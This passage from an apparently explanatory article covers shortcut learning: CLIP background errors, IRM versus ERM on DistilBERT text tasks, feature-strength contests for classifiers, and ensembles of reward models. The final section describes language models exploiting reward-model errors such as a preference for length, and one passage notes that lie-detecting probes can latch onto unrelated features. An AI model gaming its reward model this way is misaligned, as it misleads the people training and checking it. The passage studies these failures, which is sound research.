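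Agarwal and colleagues also dispute that backgrounds explain the drop. They divided each picture into regions, blocked CLIP from using each region in turn, and measured how much the match between picture and label fell. They counted an error as background-driven if the regions that mattered most lay mainly in the background. CLIP got 32.1% of the easier pictures and 46.6% of the harder ones wrong, but only 6.2% and 7.3% of those errors were background-driven. Background-driven errors therefore account for about 1.4 of the 14.5 percentage points between the groups. More often, CLIP confused similar species, such as a jaguar with a cheetah. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) likewise argues that backgrounds alone cannot explain CounterAnimal's gaps.

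The method probably misses some of the background's influence. Suppose CLIP's prediction depends mainly on the bear in an image, but two species get similar scores and the grass makes the wrong one score higher. The bear is still the most important region, so the method would count the error as a confusion of similar species.

The effect was much larger in their own experiment with changed backgrounds. They took 50 pictures from each of 33 ImageNet classes, of both objects and animals, and used an image-editing model to put the subject of each picture into 20 different settings. CLIP's accuracy fell by 23.8 points on average, with almost no change for some classes and a drop of over 50 points for others. Part of this drop may come from the editing itself, which could be tested by swapping the original background for another of the same type.

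CLIP's robustness relative to other models also depends on the cues in the test. *From What to How* (2025) reports that CLIP was less easily fooled than linear classifiers by spurious visual cues, but more easily fooled by ambiguous labels (such as "crane", a bird or a machine) and by text in images. Some of the spurious cues tested were already known from ImageNet, which may have favoured CLIP. Broad pretraining can reduce a model's reliance on one dataset's shortcuts but still leave it relying on others.

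### IRM on shortcuts in text

Researchers can insert a shortcut into text and control how its reliability changes between environments. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) did this with DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*. They froze the network and trained only a linear last layer on its 768 features, so ERM and IRM differed only in how they weighted the same features.

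The three tasks were to predict whether readers found an Amazon book review helpful, to sort news articles into four topics, and to tell thrillers from romances by their plot descriptions. For each task, they created a shortcut in three ways:

- **The label causes the shortcut.** They inserted a neutral word, such as "moon" or "sun", before common words like "the". It matched the label 70% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, but never at test.
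- **A hidden variable influences both.** The inserted word reported this variable wrongly 1% of the time in one environment, 10% in the other and always at test.
- **Selection links them.** They chose texts so that an existing property, such as a review's star rating or a text's length, matched the label in 70% or 90% of cases in training and never at test.

Each cell of the table gives the OOD accuracy of ERM, then that of IRM.

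| Origin of the shortcut | Book reviews | News | Plot descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caused by the label | 11.7%, 67.2% | 41.7%, 79.8% | 14.7%, 72.8% |
| Hidden variable | 50.1%, 63.8% | 24.4%, 69.9% | 62.2%, 69.1% |
| Selection | 54.4%, 72.1% | 75.6%, 83.6% | 20.9%, 70.1% |

IRM had the higher OOD accuracy in all nine cases, but its ID accuracy was 2 to 12 points lower. This is the result we would expect from the argument for invariance when differences between two environments show that a shortcut is unstable. It also supports the view that ordinary features are good enough and only the weights are wrong, because IRM found better weights without fitting them to the test data. The experiment provides little evidence about diversification because each task had only one designated shortcut.

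Other results in the paper are less favourable to IRM. While searching for a good penalty strength, Grunenwald and colleagues compared the methods at different levels of label noise. With a hidden variable, ERM beat IRM on all three tasks, at all four noise levels and for all four penalty strengths. On news with 20% label noise, for example, ERM got 81.4% and IRM got between 77.0% and 78.3%. This contradicts their statement that every version of IRM consistently outperformed ERM. These figures are averages over different correlation strengths, which might explain why they differ from the main results, but Grunenwald and colleagues do not reconcile the two.

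ERM also did about as well as IRM, or better, on news with accurate labels when the label caused the shortcut. Its accuracy was 80.7%, while IRM's ranged from 67.7% to 80.9%, depending on the penalty. This fits Arjovsky and colleagues' expectation that ERM can succeed when the text nearly determines the label. Grunenwald and colleagues chose the penalty by its OOD accuracy, so IRM had some of the help from the test environment that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz objected to.

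Grunenwald and colleagues then tried a naturally occurring correlation, between gender and profession in short biographies. They selected biographies so that the person had the profession's usual gender in 99% of cases in one training environment, 80% in the other and 0% at test. They also made 25% of the training labels wrong. Across ten pairs of professions, IRM raised average accuracy from 43.4% to 78.8%. It helped most with similar professions, where the rest of the text gives less information. But for attorneys and paralegals, its accuracy was only 47.1%, which is worse than guessing.

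The last experiment used actors' names in film reviews as the shortcut. Morgan Freeman's name usually appeared in positive reviews and Adam Sandler's in negative ones. The IRM figures here are for the strongest penalty.

| Test reviews | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| No added name | 75.9% | 71.6% |
| Name agrees with the review | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| Name contradicts the review | 57.4% | 67.1% |
| All test reviews together | 73.9% | 70.4% |

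ERM had the higher overall accuracy and IRM the higher worst-case accuracy, so the choice between them depends on how often names are misleading. With a weaker penalty, IRM had a slightly higher overall accuracy than ERM (74.5%) but kept most of its reliance on names. The strongest penalty overcorrected, so adding Adam Sandler's name to a positive review made IRM more likely to classify it correctly.

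### When the training data cannot distinguish two features

In all these experiments, IRM had two environments to compare. With only one environment, the data give no reason to prefer either of two features that always occur together. For example, if a classifier is trained to tell code from prose, but all the code contains Spanish text and all the prose is in English, it can label each example correctly by its language or by whether it is code or prose. The two methods give different predictions only on new combinations, such as Spanish prose.

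Researchers have run this kind of contest with Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, using 37 features of short passages. For features A and B, they measured the classifier's log-odds in favour of A's answer over B's on each of the two new combinations, and averaged the results:

D(A, B) = ½ [log-odds on combination 1 + log-odds on combination 2].

They then gave every feature a strength s, much like a chess rating, chosen so that

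D(A, B) ≈ s_A − s_B.

If A's strength is 3 units higher than B's, the classifier favours A's answer by odds of about 20 to 1. Strengths fitted to the other contests predicted the winner of a new one 92.4% of the time when the whole model was fine-tuned, and 96.5% of the time with linear probes on frozen features. Language was one of the strongest features, while lying, harmful advice and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistakes) were among the weakest. A classifier meant to detect lying could therefore instead learn almost any other feature that accompanied the lies in its training data.

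The weaker feature was often available to the model. Naming it in the prompt usually shifted fine-tuning towards it but barely changed the probes. A feature's strength in the probes depended mostly on how much it changed the network's average activations. This suggests that a last layer fitted to biased data relies on the most prominent feature, whether or not it is the intended one.

These results are preliminary. A language model wrote most of the passages, AI tools carried out most of the work, and the person in charge thought it more likely than not that at least one conclusion was wrong. In some pairs, reversing which values occurred together in training changed which feature was stronger, so strength is not a fixed property of a feature.

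If these results hold up, they suggest a limit to the use of ensembles. In MultiColorMNIST, the coloured patches were equally good shortcuts, so networks with different random starting weights relied on different ones. But when one feature is much stronger than the other, every member of an ensemble will probably rely on it, and averaging their outputs will not recover the weaker feature.

### Reward models

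A reward model scores a language model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The answers therefore drift towards whatever the reward model overrates. If it has learned that people prefer long answers, for instance, answers will get longer even when they don't get better. An ensemble of reward models should help if its members overrate different things.

As with other models, the benefit of averaging reward models depends on how correlated their errors are. If five reward models have independent errors of equal variance, averaging their scores reduces the error variance to a fifth of a single model's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls only to 60%, and adding more models cannot bring it below half. Training against the average also favours answers that all the models overrate.

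Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested ensembles of reward models in *Helping or Herding?* Reward models with similar in-distribution accuracy gave quite different scores once the language model's answers had shifted away from the reward models' training data. Ensembles reduced the resulting over-optimisation, and worked better when their members came from separate pretraining runs than when they differed only in fine-tuning. But the language model could still exploit errors that all the members made. This is what one would expect from the argument for diversification if the members share some spurious features and differ in others.

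*WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) averages the weights of several fine-tuned reward models instead of their scores. In summarisation experiments, a language model trained with the averaged reward model won 79.4% of comparisons against one trained with a single reward model. In the simplified theory of Lin and colleagues, weight averaging gives extra influence to features that the models share. This helps if those features make an answer good, but not if the models all reward length. Ramé and colleagues say that WARM would probably keep a preference for length if every reward model had one, and suggest invariance penalties or last-layer retraining for such cases. Both remedies need data in which the relation between length and human preference changes or disappears.
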